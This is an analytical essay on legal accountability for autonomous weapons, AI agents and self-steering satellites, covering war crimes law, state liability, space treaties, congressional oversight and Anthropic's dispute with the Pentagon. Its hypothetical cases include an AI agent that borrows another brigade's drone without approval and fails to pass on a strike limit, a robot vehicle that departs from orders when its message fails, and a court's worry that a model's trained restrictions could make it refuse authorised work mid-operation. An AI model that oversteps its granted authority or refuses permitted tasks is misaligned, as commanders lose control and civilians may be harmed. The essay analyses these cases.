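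*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses the term *fatalists* for those who think the gap can't be closed and *deflationists* for those who think existing institutions can cope. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leans towards the deflationists, because most countries have elaborate systems of civil and criminal liability. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), the operator ordinarily answers for a tool that works as specified, and the manufacturer may answer for one that doesn't. This rule is hard to apply when a machine has no operator. But as *Warfare* (2026) points out, somebody decided to use the weapon, and that person may be a better candidate for blame than the machine.

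The responsibility gap therefore seems real but narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. It is widest in international criminal law, when people were careless without realizing it.

### Guilt for the launch itself

Article 28 applies "in addition to other grounds of criminal responsibility" (Public.Law). A prosecutor can therefore charge the commander with his own act of launching the drones, without relying on command responsibility.

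The obstacle is Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge unless another provision applies. For a result such as a civilian's death, he must have meant to cause it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events" (Public.Law). Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, does not seem to be enough. The UN mission on Iran relied on recklessness in its finding about Minab, and that reasoning alone would probably not secure a conviction at the ICC. A national court could apply a lower standard, such as that for manslaughter.

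Direct liability fits decision-support software better, because a person orders each strike. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes an invented case in which an ally's model recommends a target at 2:47 a.m. with a confidence of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for his lawyer. If he approves and the target is a family home, a court can judge him on the order he gave without deciding whether software can commit crimes. But he might then answer for a recommendation he could not check, which would make him another moral crumple zone, an outcome that *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) warns against.

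The duty to test and limit a weapon partly addresses that worry, because it applies when people still have time to think. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons for legality, and Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible precautions. The brigade commander could have chosen a smaller square, excluded the main road or shortened the search. If he did none of these, a court could examine that choice without explaining what the drone detected.

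Software updates complicate the duty to test, so The Cove proposes that Australia decide when a change to targeting software requires a new legal review. It also suggests that operators read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each one aloud. This would take some of the 90 seconds, but it would leave good evidence of what the commander had been told.

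### When the state answers instead

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own. An army is such an organ, so Malik and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter who or what carried out the attack. Under Article 7, the state is also responsible when an organ exceeds its orders.

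Malik and colleagues criticise lawyers who rely on Article 8 instead. That article concerns groups outside the state, and courts apply it using a demanding test from Nicaragua's case against the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The court did not attribute the rebels' conduct to the United States, even though it had financed and equipped them and selected their targets. Lawyers do not have to meet that test to attribute the actions of an army's own drone to the state.

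The victims' government must show both that the attack is attributable to the state and that it broke a rule. If the Army tested the drone properly and took every feasible precaution, hitting the minibus may have been a lawful accident for which the state owes nothing.

A state suing another must also find a court that can hear the case, and the ICJ can do so only if both states have consented in some form. Iran sued the United States there over Flight 655, the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without accepting legal liability. The families received more from the settlement than any prosecution had given them, though few people would call it full accountability.

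Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed *war torts*. A tort is a civil wrong for which the remedy is usually money. A state would owe compensation for serious wrongs caused by its autonomous weapons, without anyone having to prove that a person was at fault. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that she turned to the state because no individual in such cases acts with the intent required for a crime.

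War torts would probably help victims more than any other proposal, since victims wouldn't have to prove what a commander was thinking or obtain classified logs. They would also give defence ministries a financial reason to test carefully. The main objection, which Human Rights Watch also raised in 2015, is that compensation without fault does not punish anyone. A rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. States would also have to agree to pay, and those with the most autonomous weapons have the least reason to agree. War torts would therefore work better alongside criminal law than in place of it.

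### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think the debate puts too much weight on control. They point out that officers don't control every act of their human subordinates either. Many Western armies use *mission command*, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to do the job. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to direct machines the same way, giving a robot their intent and letting it act within those bounds. This also suits places where an enemy jams the radio.

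Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, had already used the phrase for a scheme of "advance control directives", in which people specify beforehand what a system may do in various situations. Devitt modelled the scheme on the medical directive that a patient signs before losing the ability to decide. It depends on a list of bounded actions, while the 2026 version gives the machine more room to interpret.

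Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a wooded route and tells the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander hears of it partway through and approves.

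This is sensible for an ambulance, where waiting could kill the patient, but it would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose the attack drone lost its radio link and went 7% beyond its assigned square because its software calculated that this served the commander's purpose. Under the current Pentagon directive, the drone should break off or get further input from an operator. A commander's later approval could not undo a strike, and would make it unclear whether he had ever authorised the strike.

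The most important objection is that mission command depends on mutual trust between commander and subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues rate a machine's capacity for mutual trust as "No", as did the earlier study by Robert Bunker that they revise, but they argue that one-way confidence in the machine can be enough. They also raise Bunker's "Yes and No" to a qualified or plain "Yes" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. They support those higher ratings mostly with the vehicle story, which they wrote themselves and which shows only what they hope machines will do.

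*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) clarifies the objection by separating two kinds of trust. *Performance trust* is the belief that someone or something is reliable and capable. *Moral trust* is the belief that they are sincere and ethical. Good test results can justify performance trust in a drone. An officer who sends a lieutenant to clear a village also trusts her to refuse if the job turns into a massacre. The lieutenant knows she may go to prison if she doesn't refuse, whereas a drone has nothing to lose. Performance trust alone may be enough to let a drone steer around a tree, but it is a weak basis for letting it decide whom to kill.

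Hepworth and colleagues also argue that a "chain of responsibility is always present", because a human always makes the decision to deploy the machine. Someone does always have a duty, but that does not by itself make anyone in the chain criminally liable. They suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank, but a rank would not turn a robot into a subordinate who can commit crimes under Article 28. The proposal is more useful for writing orders than for closing the legal gap.

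### When one AI agent directs others

Under meaningful human command, a machine could divide its task and delegate the parts to other machines. Suppose the brigade commander gives the mission to a planning agent and forbids attacks within 500 metres of houses. The planner passes the search to a second agent. That agent runs short of drones and borrows one from the neighbouring brigade without either commander's approval. It sends the drone the target list but not the 500-metre limit, and the drone destroys a farmhouse.

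Under an old legal rule, someone acting as an agent may not delegate their authority without permission from the person who gave it. Blycha and colleagues explain that the rule doesn't govern software, because an AI agent is not legally an agent. They add that the reason for the rule may apply even more strongly to AI, which can create further agents faster than anyone can review them. If one agent creates ten others and each of those creates ten more, a commander who spent a minute reviewing each of the 110 delegations would need almost two hours.

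Commercial systems have the same problem. *RAILS* (2026) describes a logistics agent with a limit on fees. The agent passes a booking to a broker agent, which passes it to a carrier agent, which agrees to a price above the limit. The paper describes who should bear the loss as "the question with no canonical answer".

For the farmhouse, much depends on what the first commander ordered:

- If he forbade the planner to pass on its authority and the software did so anyway, he is probably blameless. Investigators should look at the people who built, tested and approved the software.
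- If he allowed it and required every agent to keep the 500-metre limit, the software's failure to pass on the limit is again the main fault.
- If he never considered the question, he may have been negligent, because he gave a machine the power to spread his authority without setting any bounds.

The neighbouring commander would have to explain why another unit's software could take his drone. If the attack was unlawful, the state would answer for both brigades in any of these cases. If the drone belonged to an ally, the two governments could argue about whose conduct the attack was, since each answers for its own forces.

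*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At set points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. Accepting liability might work for a company's insured agent, but an insurer cannot take on criminal punishment for what a drone did. A military version would have to rely on stopping and asking, so a loss of radio contact would end the mission.

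Blycha and colleagues would instead give each new agent a digital credential that can never carry more authority than its creator's, with a record leading back to a named person. Australia's rules already require such a person, the Accountable Officer. Under this design, the borrowed drone in the farmhouse case should have received the 500-metre limit automatically or refused the task. The design is promising, but it would enforce only the limits that someone had written down, and Blycha and colleagues still list empirical validation among their open questions.

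### A false error rate

We can now apply each route to the minibus case. Suppose the test report states that the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for an armoured one. The true figure is one in 50, and the report understates it because the testers used clean vehicles in clear weather. The square contains 100 civilian vehicles, and the drones scan each one once.

- Wrong attacks to expect at the stated rate: 100 × 0.001 = 0.1
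- Chance of at least one: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%
- Wrong attacks to expect at the true rate: 100 × 0.02 = 2
- Chance of at least one: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The commander's criminal liability depends mainly on what he believed when he launched.

| Route | He reasonably believed the report | He should have doubted it | He knew it was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | No | No | No, unless a subordinate committed a crime |
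| Direct liability at the ICC | No | No | Possibly |
| National criminal or military law | Probably not | Possibly, for negligence | Probably |
| State responsibility | Possibly, if the Army failed to check the figure | Probably | Almost certainly |
| War torts, if states adopted them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the commander reasonably believed the report, he made a mistake of fact. Under Article 32, such a mistake excludes guilt only if it negates the required mental element (Public.Law). Here it does, because he thought there was a 10% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle and so was not aware that it would happen. The state is in a weaker position than he is, because the Army could have repeated the tests in dust and rain, and its failure to do so could breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

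He might instead have noticed that the report covered only clear weather and launched in a dust storm without asking about it. That looks negligent. The words "should have known" in Article 28 would fit his case, but they apply only to crimes his forces committed, and the drone committed none. This is the clearest example of the responsibility gap, which national law can fill if prosecutors are willing to bring the case.

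In the worst version, another brigade had already warned the commander of the true rate, so he knew there was an 87% chance of at least one wrong attack. It is arguable whether that amounts to awareness that deaths "will occur". If he planned three such missions, the chance would rise to 99.8%, and he could hardly claim to have hoped that no wrong attack would happen. The prosecutor would also need a specific crime. The closest is probably launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, so the court would have to weigh the expected deaths against the value of destroying the armoured vehicles.

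The people behind the false figure may be more to blame than the commander. A testing officer who hid the bad results, knowing that civilians would die, might have committed a crime. Her superior could then face ordinary command responsibility, because she is a human subordinate. The manufacturer would be harder to sue. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by relatives of Flight 655's victims against the government and the companies that had helped build the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system, because the claims arose from combat. Lawyers for the minibus victims would face the same obstacle, even if they could prove that the company knew the true rate.

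## Which state answers for an autonomous satellite?

When an army's drone hits a minibus, the state can be responsible because the army is part of the state. Space law also makes states answer for private companies. If a SpaceX satellite wrecked a Chinese one, China could claim compensation from the US government, even if no American official knew that the satellite was about to move.

### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

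Most of the rules come from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. In the text published by the United Nations (2002), four articles matter most for a satellite that steers itself:

- Article VI makes each state responsible for its "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision".
- Article VII makes a state liable for damage to other states if it launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility.
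- Article VIII lets the state that registered an object keep "jurisdiction and control" over it.
- Article IX requires "due regard" for other states' interests, and consultation before any activity that a state has reason to believe would cause potentially harmful interference.

None of them requires a person to approve a manoeuvre. "Control" in Article VIII is a legal power. The United States can order SpaceX to change how its satellites behave, but it doesn't need to operate them itself.

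Several states can answer for the same satellite. In December 2025 a Chinese rocket carried an educational satellite for Nepal. China is a launching state, and Nepal probably is too if it procured the launch. Launching states are fixed at launch. If a company in another country later bought the satellite, the treaty would not release them, although they might no longer have any say in how it moved.

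### Who pays for damage

*Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that Article VII does not explicitly require fault and is not clearly connected to Article VI. The 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Liability Convention) settles part of this by distinguishing damage on Earth from damage in orbit.

A launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage its satellite causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The state would be liable whether a person or a computer had been steering. In 1978 a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later agreed to pay C$3 million.

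A launching state is liable for damage its satellite causes to another state's satellite in orbit only if the state, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. The Liability Convention doesn't define fault. Because software is not a person, a claimant has to find a human failure behind the manoeuvre, such as an engineer who set a reckless threshold, an operator who ignored a warning, or a regulator who never examined the system.

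The claimant state must normally present its claim through diplomats within a year. If negotiations don't settle the claim within another year, either side can demand a three-member Claims Commission. The commission's award is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be. Otherwise, they only have to consider it in good faith.

### Supervising a satellite that moves itself

The treaty doesn't explain what "continuing supervision" involves. On the strictest reading, an official would approve each manoeuvre. SpaceX (2026) told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses its satellites, that they had made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 95 hours a day, which is work for about a dozen officials. A government could afford that, but the officials would have little to check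 the software's answer against and would probably approve nearly everything.

It makes more sense for the state to supervise the rule the software follows. The regulator would need to know the rule, see how it performs, check the company's reports against other evidence, and be able to order a change.

The United States does some of this. SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. But SpaceX describes its reports as voluntary commitments, which the FCC wrote into its orders, and says few other operators have to report their manoeuvres. The reports also give half-yearly totals, which can't show whether any particular manoeuvre was sensible.

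An independent check on satellites' planned manoeuvres may be coming. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User* describes a US civil system that can screen them for possible collisions. If operators had to use it, a government could spot a dangerous manoeuvre before the satellite made it.

### One collision and several near misses

On 10 February 2009 Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military one, collided about 790 kilometres above Siberia. The United States could have argued that Russia was at fault for leaving a dead satellite in a busy orbit, and Russia could have replied that only the American satellite could manoeuvre. Russia was also arguably a launching state of both satellites, because a Russian rocket had launched Iridium 33 from Kazakhstan. Neither government seems to have filed a claim, so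 the collision did not clarify what fault means.

If the European Space Agency's satellite Aeolus had collided with a Starlink satellite in 2019, it would have been an easier case. MIT Technology Review's *One of SpaceX's Starlink satellites almost collided with a weather forecasting satellite* (2019) noted that operators still relied on human observation and intervention. A claimant could have pointed to the update that SpaceX's staff missed and to whoever maintained its faulty paging system. If avoidance were fully automatic, a claimant might have no missed message to point to.

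In December 2021 China complained to the UN that its space station had twice had to dodge Starlink satellites that year. It said one satellite had been manoeuvring continuously and that the satellite's strategy was unknown. Listner, in *China, Article V, Starlink, and hybrid warfare*, quotes the United States' reply that neither approach had met its criteria for an emergency warning, and that it knew of no attempt by China to contact the US military or the satellites' operators beforehand.

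Both governments could be right, since the station's controllers had good reason to move if they couldn't predict the satellite's course, even if better data would have shown little danger. Listner finds it curious that China relied on Article V, which requires states to report "phenomena" that could endanger astronauts. Article IX, which covers due regard and consultation, seems a better fit.

A near miss in December 2025 produced a similar dispute in the other direction. Thubron reports in *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has become* that Michael Nicolls of SpaceX said a newly launched Chinese satellite had passed 200 metres from a Starlink satellite and that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated with existing satellites. CAS Space, which launched the Chinese satellite, said it chose its launch windows to avoid known objects and that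 the approach came nearly 48 hours after the satellite had separated from the rocket.

These statements are compatible too, because CAS Space could have screened its launch properly and still left nobody watching two days later. SpaceX's report to the FCC describes a gap, lasting from a day to several weeks, between the end of launch screening and the start of the US military's screening of the new satellites. Chinese researchers said that orbital data appeared just under 14 minutes before the approach, according to SlashGear's *Starlink Lowers Over 4,000 Satellites Following Near-Miss With China*. Știrile ProTV's *Război spațial între China și Elon Musk* reports that they identified the satellite as one built by the Chinese company Chang Guang. If they are right, the division of work between the launch company and the satellite's owner would matter little to an American claim, because China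 would answer for both.

American companies also argue with each other. In April 2026 SpaceX told the FCC that Amazon had released satellites above the altitude the agency had permitted, forcing Starlink satellites to make 30 avoidance manoeuvres within hours. Amazon replied that it had broken no FCC rule and that SpaceX had caused the congestion by lowering its own satellites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Amazon Clash on Satellite Collision Risks* (2026). The Liability Convention does not cover damage that a state's space object causes to that state's nationals, so SpaceX could not use it against the United States. The FCC can at least demand documents from both companies, which no international body could do in the dispute with China.

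### Proving fault from the operator's own records

In August 2026 a Starlink satellite had only 30 minutes' warning of a close approach by another satellite. It had no time to fire its engines, so it turned edge-on to present a smaller target, and the two passed 134 metres apart. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause* reports SpaceX's claim that the other operator could have prevented this by announcing its manoeuvre. The account comes from SpaceX, which would also have held much of the evidence if the satellites had collided.

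Government radar can show where both satellites were and often that one changed course, but not which forecast the software used, what threshold engineers had set, or whether anyone read a warning. Those facts are in the operator's logs, which the Liability Convention does not expressly empower a Claims Commission to demand. A claimant could instead sue the company in an American court, where a judge can order disclosure, but the state could not then pursue a claim under the Convention for the same damage.

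The best evidence is probably a forecast that the operator published before the collision. Many operators upload their planned trajectories to Space-Track, a US military website, which puts a dated copy outside the company's control. Investigators could compare the forecast with the radar track to find any unannounced manoeuvre. Such a manoeuvre would still not prove fault. UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after Starlink close approaches* reports Nicolls as saying that no global treaty or standard requires operators to share positions and manoeuvres. The claimant would have to argue that failing to announce the manoeuvre breached the general duty of due regard.

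### When both satellites dodge

Suppose satellite A belongs to a company in State A and satellite B to a company in State B. Both orbit at an altitude of 550 kilometres on crossing paths, and each company publishes its satellite's trajectory every hour.

- 12:00: the published trajectories put both satellites at the same point at 13:00.
- 12:05: each satellite's software plans to climb one kilometre, assuming that the other will hold its course.
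- 12:12: both fire their thrusters.
- 13:00: both arrive one kilometre higher and collide.

A short forward push raises a satellite by Δh = 2TΔv/π half an orbit later, where T is the time for one orbit and Δv is the added speed. Here T is about 5,730 seconds, so a climb of 1,000 metres needs Δv = 1,000π / (2 × 5,730) ≈ 0.27 metres a second. The push delays both satellites by about 0.3 seconds, so they still meet. If only one moved, they would miss each other by at least a kilometre.

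Both programs worked as designed, so the question of fault depends on what people did beforehand.

| What investigators find | Likely result between the two states |
|---|---|
| Both companies followed normal practice, and no agreement settled who should move | Uncertain, and perhaps neither state pays |
| An agreement required satellite B to hold its course | State B is at fault |
| Company A had not published its trajectory | State A may be at fault, but no treaty clearly required publication |
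| Both companies had seen this failure in simulations and left the software alone | Both states are at fault |

Even in the first case, a claimant could argue that the companies should have foreseen that both satellites might dodge, since NASA and SpaceX had agreed in 2021 on a rule to prevent this. That argument seems fair against large operators but harsh against a university with a single satellite.

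Suppose company A's log records that it sent its new plan to company B at 12:08, and company B denies receiving it. The log shows at most that company A's computer sent something. A copy held by an independent coordination service would show that the plan reached someone outside company A.

Debris from the collision then destroys a satellite worth $60 million that belongs to State C. State C must prove fault by State A or State B, or by people they are responsible for. If both are at fault, State C can demand the full $60 million from either of them. If nobody can establish how much each was to blame, for example because the logs are inconclusive, State A and State B split the cost equally, at $30 million each. State C gets nothing if it can't prove any fault. If the debris had done the same damage on the ground, State C would not have needed to prove fault.

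### Notification, shared data and a presumption of fault

SpaceX wants every operator to publish its trajectories and announce manoeuvres in advance. Tesla Mag reports that Starlink satellites encountered about 650 manoeuvring satellites from other operators in 2026, and that the operators shared trajectories for only about half of them. Some operators withhold trajectories to protect commercial information, while others can't get their governments' permission to share them.

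Sayers (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*, describes Chinese and Russian organisations as particularly secretive, though some American, European and Japanese operators also refuse to share information. He adds that in October 2025 China and NASA cooperated for the first time to avoid a collision, but told each other only what they had to.

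SpaceX is right that one operator's secrecy endangers others. But it runs about two-thirds of the active satellites in low orbit, so it would benefit more than anyone from its rivals' data. Its free coordination platform shouldn't be the only archive, because SpaceX would be a party to many of the disputes. Shared data can also be wrong. SpaceX told the FCC that some operators had published physically implausible paths, including ones that would bring a satellite in a stable orbit back to Earth.

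Both companies published their trajectories, but to save satellites A and B they also needed to agree which satellite would move. Under some of SpaceX's agreements, the operator of a satellite passing through Starlink's orbits is responsible for moving at first, and SpaceX takes over shortly before the closest approach. An agreement like this also gives a Claims Commission a specific duty to use in judging fault.

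Lawyers have also suggested a *presumption of fault*, under which an operator that manoeuvred without notice or refused to release its logs would lose the case unless it could show it had been careful. This would help claimants who can't obtain the other side's telemetry and give operators a reason to keep good records.

If the presumption applied to whichever satellite had moved last, operators might leave satellites in danger to avoid blame. If it applied to any satellite able to move, only Iridium would have had to explain itself after the 2009 collision, and not the owner of the dead satellite. A presumption based on failure to give notice, with an exception for emergencies, seems fairer. States would still have to accept it, and those that forbid their operators to share data would be the least likely to agree.

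### Military satellites

Neither treaty exempts military satellites, but armed forces have reasons to hide their satellites' movements. In the six months to May 2026, Starlink satellites manoeuvred 1,057 times to avoid Yaogan-36 04C, a Chinese government satellite that outside analysts generally regard as military reconnaissance. If a Starlink satellite hit it, China might have to choose between revealing its satellite's movements and losing its claim.

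Some military satellites also approach others on purpose. In June 2025, a Russian satellite that had been following an American one released a smaller craft, which moved even closer. According to Europa Liberă Moldova's *Sateliți Matrioșka, brațe robotizate*, DeAnna Burt, then a senior US Space Force officer, said the Americans had wondered whether the craft was a weapon or was only watching, and it turned out to be watching. Integrity Flash's *China Practices Sustained Rendezvous Operations in a Starlink-Dominated Orbit* (2026) reports that two Chinese satellites flew in sustained close formation in November 2026, in an orbit full of Starlink satellites.

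Avoidance software responds to the risk of a collision, whatever the other operator intends. An adversary who knew what level of risk triggers a maneuver could approach repeatedly to make a satellite waste fuel or leave its position. If the satellites then collided, the adversary could claim that its own satellite had held a steady course and the other side's software had steered into it.

Wall (2026), in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft*, reports that in October 2026 a Russian satellite closely approached a private American satellite that Ukraine probably uses. The United States could ask for consultations under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, but that article protects the "peaceful" use of space. Russia could reply that gathering images for an army at war is not a peaceful use.

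## Who outside the chain of command can demand an answer?

If the Army closes its inquiry into the airfield shooting without saying who approved the lower threshold for "hostile", the pilot's family could ask a member of Congress to find out. Auditors might examine the update, and the contractor already knows more about it than anyone. None of these outsiders can order the battery to cease fire, and only some can make the Army hand over documents.

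| Who | What they can compel | What they can publish | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Hearings and reports, without classified details | Nothing alone, but Congress as a whole can cut funds or change the law |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Records from federal agencies | Audit reports | Nothing |
| Pentagon inspector general | Records from the department and, by subpoena, from contractors | Reports, often with classified parts removed | Nothing |
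| Federal court | Evidence that bears on the lawsuit before it | Its judgment | An unlawful government decision |
| Supplier | Nothing | Whatever its contract and secrecy law allow | Its own future sales |
| UN experts | Nothing from an unwilling state | Findings and draft rules | Nothing |

### What Congress can find out

The Pentagon must already send Congress a yearly report on approvals and deployments of autonomous weapons, and notify it of any waiver of the senior review or change to the directive. The attack drone should appear in the yearly report. The airfield battery might not, because no senior official had to approve it. An accident doesn't trigger any of these duties, so a committee would have to ask about the shooting.

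A congressional committee can compel an answer with a subpoena, but the majority party normally controls subpoenas. In November 2026 Robert Garcia, the top Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, told members of President Trump's family and senior officials to preserve documents. The White House counsel, Will Scharf, replied that Democrats were not yet in the majority and could not compel anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January and could then try to subpoena the unpublished report on Minab.

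The White House has prepared for requests from Congress. On 16 November Scharf told agencies to get his office's approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. Four days later Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the administration about any congressional inquiry and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Companies that refuse could lose their contracts. Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026) identifies the contractor order as Executive Order 14438 and reports that it covers both pending and future requests.

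Executive privilege keeps White House deliberations confidential, so it probably shouldn't cover an engineer's email about a threshold. But under the order, the White House is the first to decide whether the privilege applies, and a company that depends on Pentagon contracts has little reason to dispute that decision. A committee could subpoena the engineer's company, which the Army's investigating officer could not do, but it might then spend months in court before it saw the email.

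### The 2027 defence bill

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. A Pentagon directive now sets that standard. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive, and the current one has been ordered to do so, but only Congress could repeal a statute.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains that the committee tried to make the phrase more specific. Under the draft, a weapon must:

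- allow human operators to supervise it
- include a way to intervene or end its operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of its target selection data and logic.

The rule on records would fill a gap in the current directive and help an investigator find out why the battery labelled the aircraft hostile. It might not settle the sergeant's dispute about her screen, because it doesn't clearly cover what the console displayed.

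The draft's rules on intervention look stricter than the directive's. Read literally, they could rule out the attack drone whenever it lost its radio link. The committee probably did not intend this, because it also urges the Pentagon in the same draft to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The final wording would have to make clear whether an automatic shutdown counts as intervention.

The draft would also write the senior review into law and require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that these weapons work against an adaptive enemy. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, so it might have to do this additional work with far fewer people. Another provision would have the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills, presumably including the sergeant's ability to read a raw radar picture.

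A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could record the laptop's mislabelling of ambulances, which the duty to report violations may not cover. The House bill contains a similar programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, so some version has a reasonable chance of surviving. On autonomous weapons, the House would mostly tell the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, leaving much more to the department's discretion.

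The Senate draft would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That is firmer than the statement of policy Congress passed in 2024. But the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

The bill is not yet final. Senate Democrats blocked debate on it in July, partly over Trump's military actions involving Iran, and the House passed its own version eight days later. In early December, negotiators were close to finishing a combined version, and party leaders were considering attaching it to a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

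If the human-judgment rules become law and the Pentagon ignores them, Congress's strongest response would be to withhold money, but it doesn't seem inclined to. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators want to give the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Working Group an additional $3 billion for drones. They could make part of that money depend on the Pentagon delivering its reports on time.

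### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO can demand records from agencies and go to court if they refuse, though it has hardly ever sued. Its recommendations aren't binding. GAO is most useful for comparing programmes, as in its survey of officials building military AI. An Army investigator looking at one battery might treat a missing approval for an update as a clerical slip, but an auditor who found the same approval missing for six other systems would have evidence of a faulty process.

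The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department, and by law the defence secretary can block an inquiry that would need access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then report the decision to the relevant congressional committees within 30 days. Targeting software would often involve both plans and intelligence, so this exception could cover many inquiries into it.

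An early warning from a watchdog can be more useful than a thorough report after an accident. NASA's inspector general published the disagreement over manual control of SpaceX's lunar lander while engineers could still change the design. A review of the battery's update process before the shooting might have helped the sergeant in the same way.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can refuse to let the military use its product for certain purposes. Anthropic tried this with Claude and lost its Pentagon business.

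Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a policy that would require every AI supplier to accept "any lawful use".

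In public, the two sides said they wanted similar things. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". They disagreed about whether a company could enforce those limits. The wording also mattered, because a commander who launches the attack drone and walks away has been involved, and the directive allows such a drone if senior officials approve it.

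On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. The phase-out may explain how Claude could still have been working inside the Maven targeting system on the first day of the war. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials had mostly kept for foreign adversaries. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels.

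Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record that the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Lin found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable reason to believe the company would sabotage its model. She held that they had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

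The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic, because it did not want judges managing how the military buys AI during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the department considered authorised and necessary (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He read the law as depending on what a company does, regardless of its motives.

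Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Her point is strong if the law is about sabotage, since Anthropic had announced its restrictions and the Pentagon could have bought another model. Katsas's more practical concern is that a restriction trained into a model might make it refuse a task that neither side had discussed, perhaps in the middle of an operation.

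The two rulings are compatible. Officials may have wanted to punish a critic, as Lin found, and the critic's product may still have carried a risk. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, but they read the law broadly. Anthropic complains that their reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That seems exaggerated, because the Pentagon would still have to show a risk, but the reading could apply to many companies that build limits into their software.

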